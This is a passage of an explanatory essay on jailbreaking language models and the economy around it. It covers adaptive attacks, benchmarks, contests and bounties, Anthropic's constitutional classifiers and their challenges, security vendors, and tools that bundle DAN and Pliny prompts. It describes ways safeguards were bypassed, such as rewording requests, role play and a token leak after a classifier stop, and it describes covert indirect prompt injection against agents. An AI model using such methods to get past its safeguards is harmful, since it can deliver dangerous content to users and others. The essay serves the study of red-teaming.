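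People can adapt as well. After GCG failed on some requests to GPT-3.5, one of its authors spent up to 30 seconds rewording each one, and nearly all of them then succeeded. Often a small change was enough, such as asking for a tutorial instead of instructions. This was an informal exercise by one expert on a now-obsolete model, but it shows how little effort it sometimes took to make a failed attack work. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that stronger adaptive attacks also get past defences designed to stop jailbreaks and prompt injections.

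DAN's writers were adaptive attackers in this sense, because they kept rewriting their prompt when it stopped working. The early benchmarks included some of the hobbyists' prompts but not this process of revision, which was probably more dangerous. A low score for AIM in 2024 was therefore good evidence that AIM no longer worked, but much weaker evidence that its users could not have found a replacement.

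Souly and colleagues tested 37 methods on three models, and no single method had an average score above 0.74 on any model. Taking the best-scoring method for each question raised the average to at least 0.95 on every model. A real attacker wouldn't know in advance which method would work, but could find out by trying them.

Fixed tests are still useful for quick comparisons. StrongREJECT's team could run a dozen attacks on all its questions in about 15 minutes for less than a dollar, so it is practical to check whether an update has weakened a model. Researchers still use the older sets for such comparisons. *Not All Turns Matter* (May 2026) used AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, although it tested attacks that unfold over several messages. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) calls HarmBench especially valuable for repeated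 rounds of safety training.

### Counting expert hours

Some developers now also report how long skilled people need to find a serious jailbreak. For its second classifiers, for example, Anthropic reported one high-risk vulnerability in more than 1,700 hours. Testers can adapt their attacks, and the result gives a rough idea of how much effort an attack takes. It is also harder for a developer to improve the result by training against a list of known prompts.

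One discovery is very little data, however. Even if testers found vulnerabilities at random and at a steady rate, one in 1,700 hours would be statistically compatible with a true average anywhere from one every 300 hours to one every 67,000. The rate is unlikely to be steady, because testers learn as they go and share what they find.

The significance of the total hours also depends on who did the testing. A hundred people spending 17 hours each might never get past the obvious tricks, while one expert like Pliny, working for months, might develop something new. To compare two companies' figures, a reader would need to know the testers' experience and pay, how much they knew about the defence, and what counted as a success.

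The time it takes to find a jailbreak is also a poor guide to the harm it can do. A jailbreak that takes 500 hours to find may take seconds to copy, and it may get a chatbot to produce anything from a rude joke to a working cyberattack. Measuring harm requires a separate judgement of severity, such as the Cyber Jailbreak Severity rating.

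## Competitions, bounties and the search for a universal jailbreak

In 2022, hobbyists attacked chatbots without pay and chose their own targets. A company that wants people to spend thousands of hours attacking one safeguard has to give them a reason to do it. It can use a game, a competition, a bug bounty or a contract, which differ in who chooses the target, who keeps the attacks and who gets the money.

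In a game, the organiser sets puzzles and people play mainly for fun or practice. In a competition, the organiser sets the targets and players compete for a fixed pot of money, often supplied by the companies whose models they attack. In a bug bounty, the company that owns the system decides in advance what counts as a fault, pays only the people who find one, and normally keeps their reports. In a contract, the client chooses the target, owns the results and pays for the tester's time even if the tester finds nothing.

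A bounty hunter who finds nothing goes unpaid, whereas a contractor still earns a fee. Competition sponsors know their costs in advance, however many attacks they receive. Organisers use the names loosely, though. CrowdStrike's *Agents of Chaos* (2026) was called a "game" but offered $100,000. Anthropic's public challenge of February 2025 had levels like a game, prizes like a competition and reward terms posted on a bug bounty platform.

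### Open contests, 2023 to 2026

HackAPrompt, held in 2023, was the first of these contests to collect attacks on a large scale. *Ignore This Title and HackAPrompt* (Schulhoff, Pinto et al., 2023) describes ten challenges, each built around an application that performed a task such as translation. Entrants had to make the model print a fixed, harmless phrase or reveal a hidden key. This was closer to prompt injection than to getting forbidden information, but a program could check the answers, and nobody had to produce anything dangerous.

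More than 2,800 people wrote over 600,000 prompts, competing for $37,500 in prizes. The cash awards listed in the paper come to $16,500, so sponsors' credits apparently made up most of the rest. Entrants solved nine of the ten challenges within a few days, although the organisers had thought the challenges were robust. Nobody solved the tenth, which accepted only emojis.

The rules strongly affected what people tried. The organisers expected GPT-3 to be the most popular target, but entrants favoured ChatGPT, which earned double points, and Google's Flan-T5, which had a separate $2,000 prize. Long prompts lost points, so people shortened theirs as the deadline approached. The success rate was 83% for the prompts people formally submitted and 8% for those they tried out on the practice page.

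The public test at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, followed in August 2023. Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages* lists models from eight developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The White House supported the event, and Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, called it the first public assessment of its kind. The organisers matched their 21 challenges to the government's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, so the targets came more from public policy than from company rules.

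According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people took part over two and a half days, including 220 students flown in from 18 states. Participants submitted 6,384 conversations for grading, and judges accepted 2,702, or 42% (the slides give 45%, which does not match those counts). The three winners each received a graphics card worth $4,500.

The easiest challenge at DEF CON was to make a chatbot get its arithmetic wrong. ITPro Today's *Hackers Competed to Uncover AI Chatbots' Weaknesses* reports that judges accepted 76% of submissions for faulty arithmetic, 61% for false geography and 45% for false claims about the law. It also reports that getting a chatbot to break its own rules was rather hard. Arithmetic errors don't bypass safeguards, so much of what people found was unreliability, not jailbreaking. When people got past safeguards, role play and requests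 for a story worked well, as they had on Reddit.

Gray Swan, a security company, opened its first contest in September 2024, inviting entrants to attack 25 anonymous models. Under the rules in *Announcing the Ultimate Jailbreaking Championship*, the first person to break a model on three harmful requests won $1,000, or $2,000 if the model was one of the last five still unbroken. Gray Swan (2024) counted 631 participants, 100,000 attempts and $40,000 in prizes. It then turned the contest into a permanent platform, the Arena.

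In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, later said that entrants in the first contest had often broken open models from Chinese laboratories within minutes. He said that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, but that skilled entrants could usually break them within about a day.

The Arena's contest in March and April 2025 was much larger and targeted AI agents, which can take actions such as changing files or making payments. Britain's AI Security Institute was the main sponsor and helped judge the results. Gray Swan (2025) reported 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and 62,000 successes. The success rate ranged from 1.5% for the most resistant model, a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to 6.5% for Llama 3.3. People still broke every model many times, which matters more than the success rate to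 an attacker who can keep trying.

HackAPrompt returned that spring, sponsored by OpenAI. Learn Prompting's *HackAPrompt 2.0 x OpenAI* lists more than $100,000 in prizes. One track covered chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons. According to Learn Prompting's *4 New CBRNE Challenges + a $65,000 Prize Pool*, the organisers raised that track's prize pool from $50,000 to $65,000 in June and added three challenges that required one template to work for many different harmful requests. Another June track, named after Pliny, produced a public dataset of about 16,900 entries.

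Gray Swan's next large contests concerned indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one with $40,000 in prizes. An attack counted only if the agent carried out a harmful action and, in most scenarios, left no sign of it in its final reply. The 464 entrants made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The success rate was 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are probably higher than a real attacker would achieve with the same number of tries, because entrants could read the agent's conversation before writing their attacks.

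On 20 October 2026 the company opened a sequel with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, and planned new scenarios each week until 2 November. The prize money was about as much as Gray Swan had paid out in all its contests up to August 2025.

### Why companies pay for a universal jailbreak

Open contests mostly reward the number of successes or the speed of the first one. For the most dangerous subjects, companies have preferred to offer a large sum for a universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers*, by Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025), defines this as a way of prompting that reliably gets detailed harmful information for the vast majority of questions in a particular field, and gives DAN as one example.

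They worry most about uplift for people without scientific training. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon would have many questions, from how to obtain materials to how to increase production. A novice cannot easily tell a correct answer from a plausible wrong one, so the jailbreak has to be reliable. It also has to work at nearly every step and elicit specific instructions, since general knowledge is available elsewhere.

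The researchers illustrate this with a process of N steps. Suppose that a jailbreak has a 60% chance of producing a detailed answer at each step, and that the steps are independent. The chance of getting detailed answers throughout is:

P(all steps answered) = 0.6ᴺ

For ten steps, this is about 0.6%. The researchers present their model as an illustration, and its assumptions favour the defender. Someone who can fill in the missing steps from a textbook or their own knowledge loses much less from a partial failure.

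Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal, because a jailbreak that got answers to only some of the questions would still have exposed worrying gaps. This is a fair criticism of the headline result, since "no universal jailbreak" can sound like "no harmful answers". It applies less to the payments, because Anthropic's private bounty did reward partial success. The choice probably also had a practical reason, since a company can write a clear rule for a jailbreak that gets answers to all ten questions, while paying for every minor failure, such as a rude joke, could become too expensive.

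People use "universal" in different senses. Anthropic calls a jailbreak universal if it works across questions, even if the attacker adapts the prompts. OpenAI's bounties are stricter and require one prompt that gets the model to answer every question from a fresh chat. According to the notes from Latent Space, Pliny uses the term for skeleton keys that work across different models. A prompt could easily meet his definition but not OpenAI's, or vice versa.

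### Anthropic's classifiers and the two challenges

Anthropic wanted to know whether its new classifiers could stop universal jailbreaks. The developers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) gives the example of allowing recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. The developers then used a model without refusal training to write many questions and answers of both kinds. To vary these, they had models translate them, reword them and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of known techniques and asked it to invent new attacks.

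The developers trained two classifiers on this material, along with ordinary questions to reduce false alarms. One classifier checks the user's input. The other reads the answer as the model writes it and estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop the model partway through. To cover a new subject, Anthropic can rewrite the list and generate new training data.

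Anthropic ran the private bounty, which tested an early version, through HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. It invited 405 of the 800 applicants, based on their available time, experience and ethical judgement, and about 183 took an active part. They had two months to find one jailbreak that would get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The reward, up to $15,000, depended on how many questions a report answered with at least half the detail that an unrestricted model would give.

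Participants sent in 113 reports, none of which contained answers to all ten questions. The most successful participant got six answers as detailed as the unrestricted model's across all their reports. Anthropic paid out $95,000. It estimated the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a range of about 3,200 to 7,400. The range was wide because Anthropic had calibrated the estimate with participants' self-reports.

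This was a good result, but the system was too strict to sell. The early version refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which makes attacks much easier to stop. The best reports also tended to exploit the grading. Some participants reworded a question until it was almost innocent, and others got answers so long that they were bound to contain some of the details on the marking list. One participant seemed to get answers to every question, but only because a programming error let the model write up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had triggered a stop. Anthropic did not count this against the classifiers, although the error would have been just as useful to a real attacker.

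Anthropic opened the public challenge on 3 February 2025. It had eight levels, each with a question about chemical weapons, and anyone could try them for a week. On the third day the company added prizes of $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work.

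Nobody passed the last of the eight levels for five days, and then four entrants did. Valen Tagliabue, one of the winners of the 2023 HackAPrompt contest, was the first. Altynbek Ismailov and Salia Asanova, who entered as a team, had a universal jailbreak, and Hunter Senft-Grupp had one that Anthropic considered borderline. Tagliabue and Andres Aldana used methods that did not qualify as universal. Anthropic rewarded all four entries, paying $55,000 in total.

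The public challenge produced a universal jailbreak in a week, while the private one produced none in two months. This does not prove that open entry works better, because the questions and grading were also different. Attackers in the public challenge had the advantage of immediate feedback from an automated grader on whether an answer was good enough, which a real poisoner would not have. Anthropic also made their task easier by leaving the classifiers unchanged all week instead of fixing weaknesses as they appeared.

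Pliny, who had demanded open data and sat out the bounty, also objected to how Anthropic ran the challenge. Latent Space lists his complaints as interface bugs, failures by the automated grader and moving goalposts. Anthropic's own review partly supports the complaint about the grader, which had refused to mark about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question. By the company's count, only 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome if the grader had worked properly. On the complaint about moving goalposts, the only change Anthropic announced during the week was to add prize money.

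The disagreement about data was more serious, because each side had a reasonable case. Participants had spent thousands of hours producing something valuable, and the company was the main beneficiary. But the successful prompts elicited detailed answers about chemical weapons, and publishing them could have helped people do the same with other companies' models. The company might have compromised by publishing the failed attempts, or by waiting until the successful prompts had stopped working.

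Anthropic has continued to use outsiders. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) thank HackerOne for operational support with human testing of the second generation of classifiers, and also thank government institutes in Britain and the United States.

### OpenAI's biology bounties

In July 2025, OpenAI adopted a similar format with its *Bio bug bounty*, which offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to get ChatGPT agent, a version that can act on the web, to answer ten questions about biological and chemical dangers. The first team to get all ten answers using several different prompts would receive $10,000. The *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) kept the same rewards that autumn but also required that the prompt set off no moderation. By April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) had only five questions but still offered $25,000.

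In July 2026, OpenAI turned these temporary bounties into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those accepted sign a non-disclosure agreement. The larger reward may mean that universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, or that OpenAI wanted more applicants. OpenAI did not report in the announcement whether anyone had won the earlier rewards, so outsiders cannot tell which.

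OpenAI has been more open about a model that anyone could download, since there was less to gain from secrecy. In August 2025, it offered ten winning teams equal shares of $500,000 for finding faults in that model, gpt-oss-20b, according to Turkmenportal's *OpenAI announced 500 000 USD vulnerability search competition* (2025).

### Who keeps the attacks

In 2023 the organisers of the large contests published most of what they collected. Since then, sponsors have more often kept the best attacks for themselves or shared them with governments.

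| Contest | Who received the attacks | Source |
|---|---|---|
| HackAPrompt, 2023 | Anyone | Schulhoff and colleagues |
| Gray Swan, March–April 2025 | The sponsoring laboratories | Gray Swan |
| Gray Swan, first indirect injection contest | Laboratories got attacks on their own models and on open ones; the British and US institutes got everything; the public got 95 attacks | Dziemian and colleagues |

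The organisers of the DEF CON test took a middle course with their dataset, which they called "semi-public" in a summary reproduced in OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024). The dataset does not identify which company's model produced each answer. This protected the companies from embarrassing comparisons, some of which would have been unfair because some developers had supplied research models with little safety training and others had supplied complete products with extra filters.

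The 95 attacks that Dziemian and colleagues released had worked on Qwen, an open model, but on none of the closed ones. This makes them fairly safe to publish but not very useful for studying how the best-defended models fail. Researchers can ask Gray Swan to run the full test for them, but they cannot inspect most of the attacks in it.

Danger explains much of the trend toward withholding attack data. The 2023 HackAPrompt prompts made a model produce a silly phrase, whereas a working attack on an agent could empty someone's bank account. But danger is not the only reason, because HackAPrompt released the dataset from its Pliny track in July 2025. Attacks are also valuable to a company that wants to train a more resistant model, and a sponsor has little reason to pay for data that its competitors will get free.

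### Cheap labour or an open door?

Entrants do much of this work unpaid. In the Arena contest of March and April 2025, 161 people won money. Croft, in *Agent Red-Teaming*, puts the number of entrants at nearly 2,000. The ten highest-ranked entrants won about $53,700 of the $171,800 in prize money, and none of them won more than $9,262 for the month's competition.

Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* divided part of its prize money equally among successful attacks. In the rules' example, each success earns $5, but up to 15,000 successes could share a $15,000 pot, so the payment could fall to $1. Entrants made 62,000 successful attacks across three such pots, so the actual payment was probably close to $1. Anyone who had earned less than $100 in total was not paid at the time, and their balance carried over to future contests. Entrants had to keep their attacks private until 30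 days after the contest ended.

Going by Anthropic's estimate of the time spent, its private bounty paid roughly $20 an hour and its public challenge about $15. Hiring contractors at, say, $100 an hour for the private bounty's 4,720 hours would have cost $472,000 instead of $95,000. That comparison exaggerates the saving, because many of those hours came from beginners whom no company would have hired at that rate. The hourly figures are also averages that include the winners, so most participants earned less.

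The best argument for prizes is that they let people prove their ability without a degree or a job in security. Fredrikson told Kahn that the top performer in the original Arena was a lawyer from Melbourne. In 2025, Gray Swan set aside $100 for each of the first 50 newcomers to succeed, and the ten best entrants could get fast-tracked interviews with the company and Britain's AI Security Institute. Schulhoff and colleagues made winners of their contest co-authors of their paper. Many early jailbreakers had been doing the same thing for free, some hoping to be hired.

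These opportunities are real, but with interviews for only ten people out of 2,000, few will benefit. Offering people a reputation is also a familiar way to get work done cheaply. Gray Swan promises that *Proving Ground*, its weekly set of practice challenges, will help people build the sort of record that leads to "high-paying security engagements". The company benefits from everyone who practises, though only some will get those jobs.

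The work is also becoming harder for outsiders. About 15,000 people belong to the Arena's Discord community, and Fredrikson said that Gray Swan had kept the number from falling only by working to hold people's interest. Fewer people are now both able and willing to attack leading models. Attacking an agent means setting up web pages, files and tools, which takes more technical knowledge than persuading a chatbot to break its rules. In Gray Swan's *Machine-in-the-Middle Challenge* (2025), conventional hacking skills mattered as much as skill with AI.

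The entry figures fit his account. The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe drew 464 people, less than a quarter of the number in spring 2025. But its prizes were also less than a quarter of the size, which may explain the drop equally well. A small group did much of the important work. The researchers found five families of nearly identical attacks that succeeded across several models and scenarios, and four of the five each came from a single person.

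Fredrikson still thinks an undergraduate from a non-technical field could become fairly competent without years of experience. He has a commercial interest in recruiting such people, but he has also watched it happen. The relaunched Arena offers beginners' challenges and training certificates, and invites the best performers to join paid testing projects. Some of Gray Swan's work for laboratories happens in private arenas, where vetted participants sign non-disclosure agreements and sometimes attack models without their usual guardrails. If the company pays for people's time there, the charge of cheap labour is weaker, but it is also harder to claim that the work is open, because newcomers first have to do well in public, often unpaid, to get in.

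## Security companies and the sale of jailbreak testing

Gray Swan's main business is selling software that attacks customers' AI systems and software that protects them. It trains both on what contestants type into the Arena. Several other companies do similar work, and larger technology companies have bought many of them.

### What customers buy

Companies that want a model or application tested before release hire a vendor to attack it and report the faults. Lakera, a Swiss company, sells this service as Lakera Red. According to The Information's *Why It Pays to Hack OpenAI and Anthropic Models*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have hired Irregular, a startup previously called Pattern Labs, to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud.

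A filter is essentially a safety classifier, sold separately, that sits between the user and the model and blocks whatever it flags as harmful. CX Today's *Cisco to acquire Robust Intelligence, the AI-focused security startup* describes an "AI firewall" that checks all of a model's inputs and outputs. Gray Swan's filter, Cygnal, lets customers write their own rules, so a bank could block investment advice that a newspaper would allow.

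Continuous scanning repeats the attacks whenever the customer changes its application. Gray Swan's Shade does this as part of the automatic checks that developers run on new code. One test is not enough because developers constantly update their models and the models' output is unpredictable (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, *garak*, 2024).

The most specialised products are the private arenas that Gray Swan runs for laboratories, where vetted testers sometimes work on unguarded models. Few companies other than the laboratories have an unguarded frontier model to test.

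Ordinary companies were slow to pay for AI security. The Information reported, in *For Startups Safeguarding AI Models, Revenue Remains Modest*, that HiddenLayer, which sells software to protect models from attacks, had more than $5 million in annualised revenue. The company told potential investors that it was aiming for $10 million at the close of 2024 and three times as much a year later. Link (2026), in *Gray Swan, The AI Security Company Trusted by Every Major Frontier Lab*, reported that Gray Swan had only a little over 20 customers when it raised $40 million in May 2026.

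### Where the companies came from

Yaron Singer, a Harvard professor, founded Robust Intelligence with Kojin Oshiba before ChatGPT was released, to protect machine-learning systems in general. Sequoia Capital's *Robust Intelligence* gives the founding year as 2019, while CTech, an Israeli technology news site, gives 2021. Sequoia is probably right, since it also lists 2019 as the year it became the company's partner. Cisco, a networking equipment maker that had already invested in Robust Intelligence, bought it in 2024.

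Gray Swan came out of Carnegie Mellon University. Its founders include Matt Fredrikson and Zico Kolter, two of the researchers behind the GCG attack. Tool Directory's *Gray Swan AI* also lists Andy Zou, first author of the GCG paper, as a founder and dates the company to 2024. Gray Swan says in Informa Connect's *Gray Swan AI* that it began by testing models for laboratories, which led it to build the Arena.

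Lakera built its business around Gandalf, a game in which players try to talk a chatbot into revealing a secret password. Tolly's *CheckPoint Acquires Lakera in AI Security Push* reports that the game has supplied more than 80 million attack data points. This material especially interested one of Lakera's investors, Citi Ventures, whose *Congratulating Lakera on its recent acquisition* (2025) says the company stood out for its proprietary training data, which competitors could not easily match. Like the Arena's unpaid entrants, Gandalf's players produced something with market value, though most were probably just enjoying a puzzle.

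Check Point (2025), an established Israeli security company, announced on 16 September 2025 that it had agreed to buy Lakera, and later completed the purchase. It did not disclose the price, but CTech's *Check Point acquires Lakera in $300 million deal to expand AI security* put it at $300 million. The same article lists similar purchases by Cato Networks, SentinelOne and Tenable. SecurityWeek counted 426 mergers and acquisitions in the security business in 2025, of which only 13 involved AI companies.

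Leonard Tang, Richard Liu and Steve Li founded Haize Labs, which wrote programs to jailbreak models automatically. AI Engineer's *Haize Labs* dates the company to 2023, while *‘No shortage of AI for the Fortune 500’* (Dina, 2026) dates it to 2024. The company may have existed for some months before its public launch in June 2024. An early job advertisement, which Jobs Radar reposted, named Anthropic, AI21 and Scale AI among the users of the company's tools.

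On 17 September 2026 Beacon Software, a Toronto holding company, announced that it had bought Haize Labs for an undisclosed sum. Beacon owns 45 software companies, whose customers range from campgrounds to construction firms. Tang became vice president of AI research at Beacon, and his team will build and test AI for its companies. The sale suggests that a company specialising in testing for the leading laboratories had other attractive options, though one sale is weak evidence about the whole market.

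White Circle, a Paris startup, is the company that most clearly grew out of jailbreaking as a hobby. Nolan (2026) reports in *White Circle raises $11 million to stop AI models from going rogue* that its founder, Denis Shilov, thought of a universal jailbreak while watching a crime thriller one evening in late 2024. The company's backers include leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

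Other companies grew out of ordinary software work. The Next Web's *The open-source AI red-teaming tool used by Fortune 500 companies* reports that Ian Webster was leading the team that built language-model products at Discord when he found that conventional security scanners did not suit those products. He and Michael D'Angelo founded Promptfoo in 2024. OpenAI (2026) announced on 9 March 2026 that it was buying Promptfoo and would build its tests into Frontier, a platform for AI agents.

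### Forum prompts in the tools

Promptfoo's main tool is open source, as are its two best-known counterparts. Leon Derczynski wrote the first of these, garak, during a sabbatical in the spring of 2023. He had just helped interview jailbreakers for *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, and Nanna Inie, who led that study, co-wrote the garak paper. Wikipedia's *Garak (software)* dates the first release to 13 June 2023. The chipmaker NVIDIA, where Derczynski now works, maintains garak.

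According to Microsoft (2024), PyRIT began as a set of one-off scripts that the company's AI red team wrote in 2022 and kept adding features to. Microsoft acknowledges garak and the academic attack PAIR as earlier work, so the forums were not the only source of these tools, although all three contain forum prompts.

| Tool | DAN | Pliny's prompts |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Seven numbered versions, from 6.0 to 11.0, and several relatives | None among its DAN tests |
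| PyRIT | A DAN 11.0 template, among others | Templates since version 0.7.0 |
| Promptfoo | One of the techniques in a set of 67 fixed templates | Downloads them from his public collection |

The documentation for garak credits "the community" for the DAN prompts but names none of their writers. The numbered versions are all switched off by default, a sign of how much they have aged. The tests that run by default include a sample from about 700 in-the-wild prompts that Shen and colleagues collected, some ready-made AutoDAN prompts, and a set of variants that combine different parts of DAN 11.0. DAN's writers never settled which parts of the prompt matter, and the variants could help show this.

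For the in-the-wild prompts, garak counts any reply without a refusal message as a successful jailbreak. Souly and colleagues found this rule misleading, so a customer whose model has a high failure rate in such a scan should read some of the answers before paying for a filter.

PyRIT uses DAN both as a test and as a starting point. In PyRIT's *Fuzzing Jailbreak Templates*, a program searches for variants of the DAN 11.0 template that work better, much as GPTFuzzer did with prompts from Jailbreak Chat. PyRIT added Pliny's prompts in version 0.7.0, according to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of pyrit*.

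Promptfoo separates old prompts from newer ones. Its *Jailbreak Templates Strategy* dates the company's fixed templates to 2022–23 and recommends them for quick, cheap checks against known attacks. Promptfoo used to call this set "prompt-injection" but renamed it because the templates are actually jailbreaks. Its *Pliny prompt injections for LLMs* describes a plugin that fetches prompts from Pliny's collection when a test runs and tries five by default. A prompt that Pliny publishes can therefore enter a company's security tests without anyone at Promptfoo copying it. OpenAI has agreed to buy the tool, which relies partly on the unpaid work of Pliny, who regularly jailbreaks OpenAI's models and opposes its restrictions.

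Other vendors charge for newer attacks. *The 0DIN Threat Feed, Live Inside Microsoft PyRIT* (Thal, 2026) describes a subscription service with more than 800 jailbreak reports and 1,300 sample prompts, each labelled with its severity and the models it affects. PyRIT users with a paid key can load the latest reports directly. To help customers search the paid feed, 0DIN uses categories based on *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, which developed its classification from interviews about jailbreaking as a hobby.

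The old prompts are still useful for checking whether an update has brought back a known weakness, but a vendor can easily make such a check sound more important than it is. NeuralTrust's *DAN Jailbreak*, for example, describes a commercial test that sends a single message and returns a pass or a fail, and a pass may only mean that the model's developer has seen DAN before.

### Testing agents

A chatbot test needs little more than a prompt and a way to judge the reply. Testing an agent, which can browse the web and use other software, takes more preparation. The tester must build a realistic setting with accounts, files and tools, give the agent a task, introduce an attack, and then check what the agent did as well as what it wrote.

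Promptfoo's *LLM agent red teaming plugins* gives the example of someone who claims to be a customer service worker and urgently asks for another customer's orders and payment details. The request contains no forbidden words and might be legitimate if it came from a real employee. The agent fails the test if it hands over records that this user has no right to see. Writing the test and interpreting the result therefore require knowing which records each user is allowed to see.

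Tools designed for chatbots are not fully suited to this work. Promptfoo warns that its fixed templates do not cover attacks on an agent's tools or attacks spread over several messages. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* notes that PyRIT does not by itself represent an agent's state, meaning what it has done so far and what it is currently doing. Testers can add this themselves if they know how to extend PyRIT.

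Testing an agent also carries risks that testing a chatbot in conversation does not. Fredrikson told Kahn that Gray Swan has its simulated environments attacked before use to see whether anything can escape, then watches for signs that an agent has found an unknown software flaw and broken out. Contestants must supervise the agents they run, and Gray Swan bans anyone who ignores a misbehaving agent.

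All this favours trained staff over amateurs. Amateurs can still contribute in environments that companies build for them, such as the Arena, but the company then decides what they can attack, whereas DAN's writers needed only a ChatGPT account. Conventional security companies also have an advantage because they already understand permissions and networks, but they are still working out their methods. When SpecterOps introduced a tool for repeatable tests in *Jailbreaker* (2026), it admitted that most testers still relied heavily on intuition to decide whether a change had made a model safer.

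### The conflict of interest

The case for distrusting these companies' public claims has three premises:

1. A company that sells protection gains customers when people believe that AI models are unsafe.
2. Announcing that a new model is broken encourages this belief and advertises the company.
3. Buyers cannot easily check the announcement.

If all three are true, vendors have a reason to exaggerate and little chance of being caught, but this does not prove that they do. Burglar-alarm companies also profit from news of burglaries, even though the burglaries are usually real.

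Security companies have a clear commercial incentive to announce that they have jailbroken a new model. Such announcements are also easy to make, because skilled people have been able to break nearly every model, given enough time. The claim was therefore likely to be true of any new model, and buyers could learn little from it about whether this one was worse than the last. Cisco's 2025 test of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, which involved the Robust Intelligence team, was more informative because it used a public benchmark.

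A jailbreak success rate means little, and buyers can't check it, unless the vendor also publishes the requests, the number of tries, the exact model version and the rule for judging answers. Vendors have a good reason to withhold dangerous prompts, but withholding them also makes weak results harder to detect.

Claims about filters are no easier to assess. Techzine repeats Lakera's claim that its system has a false positive rate below 0.5%. Suppose a company receives a million messages a day, of which 100 are attacks. At a rate of 0.5%, the filter would wrongly flag about 5,000 harmless messages. Even if it caught every attack, only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The true rate might be much lower, or it might be higher for a customer with unusual traffic. Customers would have to run their own tests to find out.

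OpenAI said that more than 25% of Fortune 500 companies, which would be over 125, used Promptfoo's tools, while The Next Web put the number at "30-plus". The two sources may have counted different things, but a buyer could not tell which figure to rely on.

Some vendors depend on the companies they test. Kolter's personal website says he co-founded Gray Swan and sits on OpenAI's board, where he chairs the safety and security committee. OpenAI is a Gray Swan client. These ties could make a tester too gentle with a model, or at least make a favourable result less convincing. There is no evidence here that they have affected a test, and Gray Swan has many reasons to protect its reputation. But people would normally expect the chair of a client's safety committee to be independent of the company that tests its products.

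OpenAI's purchase of Promptfoo raises a similar concern. OpenAI's *Red teaming* recommends the open-source version and offers large customers a managed testing service, so OpenAI now sells tests of applications that may run on its own models or a competitor's. Customers need OpenAI's written permission to examine third-party code with the service. That may be a sensible precaution against misuse, but it limits what outsiders can test.

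### The companies' reply, and what would settle the matter

The vendors' best defense is that their most knowledgeable customers keep using them. Link reports that 11 recent system cards, which developers publish to document new models, cite Gray Swan's evaluations. A laboratory can repeat an attack on its own model, so it would soon notice if a tester were inventing results. Gray Swan's founders also published influential research on these attacks before they had a product to sell.

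This is good evidence that Gray Swan can find weaknesses, but much weaker evidence that its filter, Cygnal, is the best one for a bank. Link says Cygnal is faster and more accurate than other products but gives no figures. Gray Swan also trains Cygnal on attacks from the Arena, so it might do unusually well in a test built from similar attacks.

In *Promptfoo is joining OpenAI*, Webster and D'Angelo promise to keep their tool open source and to support many companies' models. Open code helps protect the tool's independence, because anyone can inspect a test, run it again or continue a separate version if OpenAI neglects the original. But it does not guarantee that OpenAI will pay for new tests that make its own products look bad.

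Publishing test methods would settle some of the disagreement. A vendor that says it has jailbroken a model could state the model version, the settings, the number of tries and how it judged success, without printing the prompts. It could give the prompts in confidence to a university or a government institute, which would repeat the attack and publish its own success rate. If outsiders regularly got much lower rates under the same conditions, that would strongly support the charge of exaggeration, while similar rates would give buyers less reason to worry about the vendor's motives.

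Filters need a shared test that no vendor controls. It should include harmless messages, some attacks the vendors have never seen, and attacks that skilled people adapt to each filter. If every vendor's product came first only in its own tests, that would suggest the tests favor the vendors who run them. Vendors with good reputations have little reason to risk them by taking part in a shared test, so large customers would probably have to make participation a condition of buying.

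## How far jailbreakers changed what AI companies work on

Security companies put forum prompts into tools whose code anyone can inspect. It is harder to tell whether hobbyists also changed what the companies that build the models work on. OpenAI and Anthropic publish many of their test results and occasionally mention moving staff, but they rarely explain what led to a decision.

Hobbyists could supply something a company used, such as test prompts or an employee, without changing the company's priorities. For example, a company could easily use forum prompts to test a defence it was going to build anyway. Hobbyists changed a company's priorities only if they led it to do safety work it would otherwise have done later or not at all.

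Evidence that jailbreakers influenced a company's work would include the company naming the community as a reason for it, drawing a test set from users' jailbreaks, or hiring someone who became known for writing them. It would also include a change that followed a public jailbreak so closely, and fit it so exactly, that coincidence was unlikely. Timing alone is weak evidence because OpenAI updated ChatGPT several times in the winter when DAN appeared.

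### OpenAI's first responses and Anthropic's hire

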